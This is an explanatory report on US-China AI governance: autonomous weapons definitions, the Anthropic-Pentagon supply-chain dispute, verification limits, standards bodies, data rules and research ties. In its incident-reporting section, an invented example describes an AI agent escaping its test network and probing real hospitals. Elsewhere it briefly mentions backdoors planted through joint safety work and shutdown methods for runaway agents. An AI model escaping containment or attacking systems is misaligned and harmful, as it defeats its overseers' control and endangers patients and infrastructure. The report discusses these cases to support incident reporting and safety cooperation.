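Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American rule. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, although people often think it requires a human to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden missile attacks are exempt from these reviews if a person supervises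 them, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force early in 2026, when OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cited it by date. It is only department policy, so the secretary can rewrite it, though Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to its defence committees. Hegseth's January memo also created a board that can waive requirements not in statute, which would in principle include the directive's reviews. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to protect human accountability and soldiers' skills as the military adopts AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Congress has passed neither.

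China has published no comparable directive for the PLA. Its position comes from papers it has submitted in Geneva. In 2018 it listed five features of the weapons it thought governments should discuss banning:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point while they carry out a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
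- They learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

A weapon would need all five, so one with an off switch would fall outside the definition. At the time, China supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, object to a definition of this kind because it excludes nearly every system in use or close to use. They find the American definition too broad. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention, which critics say could include a sea mine.

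One proposed test is based on what a system does. Under this test, a system needs extra oversight if it depends on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets and that contributes to decisions on lethal force, even if only by advising a human. The three definitions classify the same systems very differently.

| System | American definition | Chinese definition | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
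|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s that homes in on radars | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drone that finds tanks by image recognition and can be recalled | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Maven, with a commander approving each strike | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

If the Geneva negotiators adopted China's definition of autonomous weapons, no country would have to give up a weapon that anyone has publicly shown. The definition from Simmons-Edler and colleagues would require the Pentagon to accept extra oversight of the AI system it uses most in war, which it would surely resist. A large majority of countries could therefore agree to restrict "autonomous weapons" without agreeing on which weapons the term covers.

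### Anthropic and the question of who sets American limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions from a supplier. Its January memo required contracts to allow "any lawful use". It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of defence work.

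The Pentagon argues that elected governments, unlike software companies, answer to voters for military decisions. It also says that the law already limits what soldiers may do, and that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker might object during an operation. Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and that surveillance law does not yet account for what AI can do with data the government may legally buy.

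In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

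Neither court was deciding whether autonomous weapons are a good idea or whether the Pentagon may use AI to fire them. So far, the case has shown that a supplier's conditions only weakly limit the American military when the government objects to them. OpenAI instead accepted use for "all lawful purposes" in a contract that also refers to the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy. How much protection this offers depends on whether the Pentagon keeps that policy as it is.

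The dispute makes an American promise of human control look a little less reliable to Chinese planners, since the officials who make it also fought to keep their options open. But those planners could read about the dispute in the newspaper. A Chinese company that refused the PLA could not expect to argue its case in an independent court, and outsiders would probably never hear of the refusal.

### The case for shared rules

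The strongest argument for such agreements is that AI weapons can fail in ways their owners don't intend. During the 2003 Iraq War, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after its software classified the jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and trusted the software. Newer software is also prone to what Simmons-Edler and colleagues call brittleness, a sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from those in training. In their example, an autonomous patrol on a tense border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Between nuclear powers, such an error would endanger both countries.

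A mistake involving a machine can also be easier to forgive. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people over an unmanned aircraft. The danger grows when a machine kills someone or when a government can't tell whether a person ordered the attack.

Shared rules could also give officials more time to catch mistakes. If each side automates because it fears the other's speed, a common minimum of human approval would let both slow down. When an AI-assisted report wrongly linked a Chinese ship to nuclear cargo, American officials had time to look again. They would not have that time if two automated air defences were reacting to each other.

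The Cold War offers two precedents, both of which followed dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded and translated. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 followed years of collisions and near misses between American and Soviet ships. It required ships to stay well clear of each other, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. It had no inspectors, but naval officers from both sides met every year to review it. These reviews continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts were strained.

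The United States and China have a rough equivalent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, but it has held up less well under strain. China suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024 (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has refused contact to show displeasure. A channel for AI incidents would be much less useful if China did the same with it, because accidents are most likely when relations are at their worst.

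CNAS makes the more modest case that the two governments could agree on measures that prevent accidents without putting unrealistic limits on military technology. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is doubtful about broader agreements. She told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

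### The case against, and some replies

Many opponents of these agreements object first that countries would cheat. The objection is sound for a rule that a person must approve every drone strike, because that situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma. It is much weaker for nuclear weapons, and it has little force against a phone line between the two countries. Even an unenforceable rule can do some good if it gives officers a reason to refuse orders that break it, though nobody should count on that when a country is losing a war.

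A rule requiring a human in every decision might also hurt the United States more than China, even if both sides obeyed it. A person can approve a strike only while the link to the weapon works, and the PLA plans to attack American communications. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would be operating far from home on long links, while Chinese forces would be close to their own coast. This may be the best military argument against a broad rule, and supporters of shared rules rarely address it. A rule could let weapons that lose contact keep attacking an area a commander had already approved, but such weapons would be hard to distinguish from autonomous ones.

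Others think the United States has a lead worth keeping. Trump said in September that America was ahead by at least a year, adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Measurements of public models put the gap at three to eight months, so he was probably exaggerating, at least about models. More importantly, his argument is about sharing technology, and a promise about who approves a strike doesn't reveal how a model works or slow the training of the next one. Bessent made the same distinction after Shenzhen when he said that the pledge had nothing to do with competition.

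Some also suspect that China uses talks to learn about American AI or to delay American measures. Semafor found people in Washington who believe a dialogue could backfire, and the disagreement did not follow party lines. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow (2026)) reports former American officials' view that the talks also give Washington information about China's advances, risks and weaknesses. If so, Beijing has the same worry about them. Chinese commentators claim that Trump's officials asked for the talks because they fear that China is pulling ahead (Asia Times (2026)), while Bessent has claimed that Beijing is interested because America leads. These claims conflict, and each presents the other side as the one that needs the talks.

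There is now some evidence on whether the talks delayed US chip controls. The Commerce Department published its remote-access rule for chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's ministries objected. So the talks didn't stop Washington from tightening its controls even when delay would have been most tempting. One economist quoted by NDTV thought China wanted the summit to halt the spiral of controls. Perhaps there would have been more controls without the talks, but there is no evidence of this in the record.

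### Why limits on software are hard to check

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. Human control of drones may be harder to verify by inspection, because a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may be the same machine with one setting changed.

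If each country promised to keep human approval on all its attack drones, and China allowed American inspectors in, the inspectors would need to read the drones' software to check that China was complying. But the software also shows how a drone recognises its targets, and therefore how to fool it, so no army would hand it over. Even if China did, the inspectors would have to confirm that the drones ran the same software they had read. If 100 drones in a fleet of 10,000 carried altered software, a random check of 50 would find at least one of them about 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent would require checking about 300. Technicians could also install the altered version on every drone the night after the inspectors left.

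Cryptography helps with a small part of this. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A government could give its rival the hash of a drone's software while keeping the software secret. After an accident, it could show the file to a neutral panel, which would recompute the hash to confirm that the file had not changed. But the hash doesn't prove that the drone was running that file, and every software update would need a new hash.

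Records of human approval have similar limits. A military could log who approved each strike and when, which would help its own investigators, but it would also control the log. Nor can an entry show whether the person thought about the strike or approved it without thinking, as one of four hundred in a shift.

An army may not know how its own AI system will behave. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon trained on data from many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate Europe. Tuning it to do well there may make it worse in the tropics without its developers noticing. A government could therefore sincerely promise that its weapon will recognise a surrendering soldier and be wrong, and inspectors can't verify the promise if the government itself hasn't been able to establish that it is true.

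Large-scale AI training is easier to detect because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Proposals to monitor data centres rely on this. They would not cover target recognition on a drone, which runs on a small, ordinary chip.

### Measures that need no inspectors

Some commitments can work anyway, either because a breach is visible from outside or because neither country gains by cheating.

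| Measure | Why no inspection is needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war | Agreed in 2024, absent from the Shenzhen declaration |
| Channel for AI incidents | Each government uses it to avoid being misunderstood | Agreed in September 2026, details unpublished |
| Safe distances and signals for uncrewed ships and aircraft | The other side's radar and cameras record a breach | Rules exist for encounters at sea, written mainly with crews in mind |
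| Advance notice of large drone exercises | Satellites and radar would pick up many unannounced ones | No known agreement |

The third is probably the most promising, since it builds on an existing agreement. In 2014 the two navies and about 20 others adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which covers distances, signals and radio calls. It assumes that somebody on the other ship can answer. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while its mother ship was nearby, and returned it five days later after protests. Nobody was hurt, but the two sides had no agreed procedure to follow.

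A rule modelled on the 1972 agreement might require every uncrewed vessel near a foreign warship to broadcast that it has no crew, give a radio frequency at which a person will answer, and stay a fixed distance away, such as 500 metres. It might also require a vessel that loses contact with its operators to turn away. A captain could see whether a drone boat complied without knowing anything about its software. Such a rule wouldn't stop anybody from building autonomous weapons, and both sides would ignore it in a war. The officers who met in Shanghai in November reviewed how their navies follow the 2014 code and agreed on their agenda for 2027, but neither navy has said whether that agenda includes uncrewed vessels.

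## Joint technical standards and data privacy rules

Most contact between the United States and China over AI is civilian. Companies sell products, scientists publish together, and apps collect personal data. Advocates of cooperation between the two governments often suggest starting here, with common technical standards and privacy rules. The prospects for the two are very different because American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together, while each government treats the other's access to its citizens' data as a threat.

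### Who writes AI standards

A technical standard is an agreed, published way of doing something, such as measuring a program's error rate. The main international body for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each. A project starts when two thirds of those voting approve it and enough of them promise to provide experts. A working group then writes drafts, and the members vote on the result. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. With 40 countries voting, it would take 11 votes.

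The standards are voluntary, but governments refer to them in regulations, buyers put them in contracts, and World Trade Organization rules push members to base their technical regulations on them.

ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as the committee's secretariat, which handles its votes and paperwork. An institute under China's industry ministry organises the Chinese delegates. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, under a chairman who then worked for Huawei. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) described a joint effort by Chinese government and industry to shape AI standards.

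That effort has grown. More than 100 Chinese experts take part in SC 42, and they run its working groups on data and on computing methods, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. By December 2025 they had led six published standards and were leading five more. Those six are about a tenth of the 59 standards that ISO lists for the committee, so China influences the committee's work but does not control it. Across ISO and the IEC as a whole, China is now the most active participant, while the American share of leadership posts has levelled off or declined (United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition*).

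One of the six standards covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how a person takes over from a machine. Trump and Xi have left "human control" undefined, so it is useful that engineers from both countries sit on a committee that has had to define something close to it. But the standard is civilian, and neither military has to use it.

### Who gains from a standard

A company gains when a standard adopts its method, because its rivals then have to change their products or tests. Chinese officials' stated goals include turning Chinese standards into international ones and taking leadership roles in AI governance and data, according to SESEC (2025). Western organisations benefit from standards in the same way. For example, two recent ISO/IEC standards on testing AI cite benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium based in the United States.

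The two countries could write a standard together and still use different ones. Chinese experts lead the ISO/IEC project on generative AI risks, and some of its contributors, from Alibaba Cloud, also drafted a Chinese national standard on the subject. They planned to borrow the international framework but change the specifications so heavily that the national standard would not count as an adoption of the international one. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first to gain a "first-mover advantage". A foreign company might then have to pass two sets of tests.

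Voluntary Chinese standards can also become conditions for doing business, as SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026) predicts for a new standard that assesses how well companies manage AI risk. The standard's pilot assessments cover software, internet, finance and the defence industry, so a civilian standard is already reaching military suppliers. This dual-use problem is mild, since a checklist for managing risk does little to improve a weapon.

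### Two offers to the rest of the world

In July 2025 the two governments published rival AI plans three days apart. The American AI Action Plan called for exporting American technology to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan supported standards work in ISO, the IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency, along with wider sharing of data and computing power. The Chinese plan is worded more cooperatively, but it also offers Beijing a way around American technology controls.

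A year later China created an institution to go with it. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil. The organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026)), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called it a natural development of Xi's 2023 governance initiative. Its broad published aims commit members to beneficial, safe and fair AI but do not specify who would write or enforce rules.

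By August WAICO had 38 members, and Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps (ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026)). The American counterpart is Pax Silica, an initiative on trusted supply chains for minerals, chips and AI. If countries have to choose, the split could spread to SC 42, where a dozen WAICO members voting together could block a draft. So far the older standards bodies have continued to cooperate across the two camps. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reported that European standards officials met their Chinese counterparts at the same Shanghai conference.

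Both governments are also less open with their best models than their speeches suggest. In June 2026 Washington applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, and by November China had proposed its own limits on exporting frontier models.

### Sharing safety methods without sharing capability

Many Americans object that helping China make AI safer could also help it make AI more capable. Safety work can have this effect. Developers first trained models on human ratings partly to make them behave as intended, and the method also made them much more useful. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether a joint project could advance the most capable AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or allow a partner to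 do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

They apply these to four fields and judge two of them easier than the others.

| Field | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about other equipment, or a partner hides a backdoor | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country steers the text to its own advantage | Easier |
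| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build stronger models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | The tests show how to get the best performance | Harder |

Evaluations can help make models more dangerous, a risk that is easy to underestimate. To find a model's most dangerous capabilities, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the methods they use can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers then built the technique into their products. Anyone trying to train a hacking model can also use a good test of hacking skill to measure progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

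Protocols are safer mainly because they record what both sides already know, but for the same reason they may change little. A more ambitious precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the bombs, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had such locks too. An AI equivalent would be a shutdown method for runaway agents that works on any model and reveals nothing about how to train one.

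Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on the features of each field and did not measure how often past projects leaked. They also left the benefits of cooperation for later work, so the ranking compares fields only by how dangerous cooperation would be.

### A common form for reporting AI incidents

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a copy of a hospital's software. The agent escapes the test network and begins probing real hospitals in Guangzhou. Chinese engineers see an attack coming from American servers. The two governments have agreed on a channel for such cases, but the officials using it still need to know what to say.

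Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a short, five-field template in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. The fields are filled in here for the invented case.

| Field | Entry | What the sender can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | 02:10 to 05:40 UTC, 6 March | How the company noticed |
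| Affected sector | Hospitals in one city | Names of hospitals and patients |
| Confidence in attribution | High, the server addresses match | Intelligence sources |
| Signs of spoofing | None found so far | How investigators checked |
| Containment | Company closed the agent's account at 05:40 and is searching for copies | The software flaw the agent used |

Qi wants officials to use the channel to establish whether an anomaly is real, faked or spreading, and to leave blame for later. This limit is sensible because officials can fill in the form within an hour, before anybody knows who was at fault.

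The last column matters most for security. Since 2021 China has required companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American analysts suspect that Chinese spies use them. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years. Hackers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it, and others used the tool in the WannaCry attack of 2017. Both governments therefore have good reason to leave unpatched flaws off the form.

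The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. If American companies reported every near miss and Chinese companies reported only actual damage, American AI would look more dangerous even if it wasn't. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on the type and size of incident that requires a report. A government could still file a false report, but the other side would have it on record and could compare it with its own network logs.

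In the same collection, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University proposes that source labels on AI-made videos stay readable across borders. China has required such labels since September 2025, while many Western companies use a separate standard called C2PA. Making the two compatible would not transfer any capability, but a label can also identify the person who made a video, which is dangerous for dissidents. Propagandists can usually remove labels, so labels do more to prevent honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

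### Two sets of data rules

China has general laws on data, and the United States has a narrower rule aimed at a few countries.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Cybersecurity Law (2017), Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law (both 2021) | Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data (2025) |
| Which transfers | Exports to any country | Access by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or by people and companies tied to them |
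| When the strictest rules apply | Any "important data", ordinary data on over 1 million people, or sensitive data on over 10,000 | Data on more than 100 people's genomes, 1,000 devices' locations, 10,000 people's health or finances, or 100,000 people's linked identifiers |
| What happens | The internet regulator carries out a security assessment | Data brokers may not sell, and suppliers, employers and investors must meet security conditions |

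American and Chinese rules can treat similar data quite differently. An American broker cannot legally sell the location histories of 5,000 phones to a Chinese company. A Chinese company could send the same kind of file to the United States under a standard contract, unless regulators classed it as important data, for example because it showed movements near a military base. The American rule would not cover the medical records of 5,000 people, but a Chinese company would still need the contract to send them to the United States.

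China also reviews companies for security risks. In July 2021, regulators opened a review of the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. They now require a review before any platform with data on more than a million users lists abroad.

China's privacy law gives people rights against companies but protects them much less from the state. The 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a company that refuses is unlikely to find an independent court to side with it. In the United States, separate federal laws cover health, banking and children's data, and some states have broader laws. This leaves brokers free to collect and sell a great deal of data. The Justice Department rule blocks some foreign buyers but does not limit what brokers collect, and American intelligence agencies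 also buy data from brokers.

### How personal data could help an army

American officials worry most about data that China combines from many sources. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In 2020 it charged four members of the PLA with stealing data on about 145 million Americans from the credit company Equifax. China denied involvement in both. The background-check files show who has a sensitive job, who their relatives are and where they have lived. Someone who also has credit records can identify, for example, engineers with security clearances who are in debt.

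Location data also shows how people move. In 2024 Wired and two German news outlets analysed 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany, which an American data broker had provided as a free sample. They could follow devices from American bases to homes, schools and bars. An army could use such data to learn when guards change shifts, or to infer that a unit is deploying when its phones leave their usual places. AI makes this practical because billions of points are too many for analysts to read by hand.

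An attacker could also use the data to disrupt a deployment without firing a missile. In testimony to the US-China commission, Lin (2026) discussed attacks on critical infrastructure meant to interfere with the mobilisation of forces. Knowing who runs a port's cranes and how to reach them would help with such attacks. On influence operations, according to Gertz, the commission warned in its 2026 report that combined data on Americans enables espionage and coercion "with unprecedented precision". In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that described profiles of 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy denied the account.

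This is good evidence of the ability to collect personal data and the intention to profile people. There is no public evidence that the PLA has used personal data to choose a military target. Much of that data would lose value in a war, when commanders can order soldiers to leave their phones behind. Background files stay useful longer because people can't change their past or their fingerprints.

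Chinese officials have similar reasons for concern. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency collected data from American internet companies and had broken into Huawei's servers. A 2018 American law lets courts order companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Chinese planners also know what ordinary app data can reveal, because in 2015 state media published an analysis of Didi rides that showed which ministries' staff worked latest. In 2021 Chinese authorities restricted Tesla cars, which carry cameras, at military sites. In January 2025 Washington banned Chinese software in connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year, over similar concerns about data collection.

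Beijing also wants data for growth. According to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from the US-China commission (USCC), Beijing in 2020 declared data a factor of production, like land or labour, and now uses it to power its AI, improve its intelligence collection and strengthen its military. Cory (2026) counts distillation of American models as a new part of this strategy. Chinese officials told the standards meeting SESEC attended that China's general-purpose models rely largely on foreign datasets because good Chinese data is scarce.

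### What a shared privacy rule could do

Advocates of cooperation in both countries make fairly similar arguments. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, lists privacy, bias, accountability and autonomy as subjects on which the two countries could work together. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants them to see each other as "co-risk bearers", because problems such as deepfakes cross borders whichever country leads in AI. In 2020 Beijing proposed that states not plant backdoors in products or use technology for mass surveillance of other countries.

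The American authors acknowledge obstacles, including disagreement over the role of the UN and over values. China calls its position "digital sovereignty", the principle that each state decides how to govern technology on its territory. Under it, a promise of privacy would not limit what the Chinese state collects at home, so many Americans would see the promise as worthless. Chinese critics can reply that Washington asks others to trust companies that US law barely restrains.

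The bigger problem is that both governments spy and neither intends to stop. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. They left out ordinary espionage because neither would have given it up. Security companies saw Chinese commercial hacking fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. A ban on collecting data about each other's soldiers would be even harder to maintain, because the two governments would face a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating is valuable and can be kept secret.

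A narrower agreement could still help, mostly by benefiting companies and patients. The two governments could recognise each other's standard contracts for low-risk data, or agree on how hospitals may pool anonymised scans to train a program that detects tumours. Little data would leak if it stayed in its home country and researchers sent the program to it, although the trained program can sometimes reveal individual records.

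The United States could reduce the military risk without an agreement, and so without trusting Beijing to keep one, by limiting data collection at home. A broker can't sell location histories that it was never allowed to collect, and hackers can't steal them. The limit would protect Americans from every foreign buyer, including those who go through a third country. It would not have protected the personnel files, which the government needed to keep.

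### Whether scientists still work together

In 2017, Chinese researchers overtook the British as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety. They still held that position in 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. Wired counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, compared with 134 of 4,497 a year earlier. Joint work had therefore survived three years of chip controls, but it made up under 3 percent of the conference's papers.

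Joint research has given both countries techniques with military uses. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, a design that made image recognition much more accurate. The team published the design, so any country's armed forces could use it. Critics of joint research can fairly cite this case, though excluding Chinese scientists from an American laboratory would not have kept the published design from the PLA.

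Official cooperation has narrowed. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years but limited it to basic research and left out critical technologies such as AI. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health cut Chinese institutions off from its restricted databases of patient and genetic data. China had already tightened limits on foreign access to its citizens' genetic material. Medical AI, which advocates often describe as a safe subject for cooperation, depends on this kind of data.

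Unofficial talks have continued more steadily than official ones. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI and security since October 2019 and published three reports on terminology. Standards experts also keep meeting. In November 2025 the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology met in Chengdu with more than 100 delegates, including Americans and 29 Chinese experts, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. The meeting approved a Chinese-led report on trends in intelligent unmanned systems, a subject that would also interest both armed forces.
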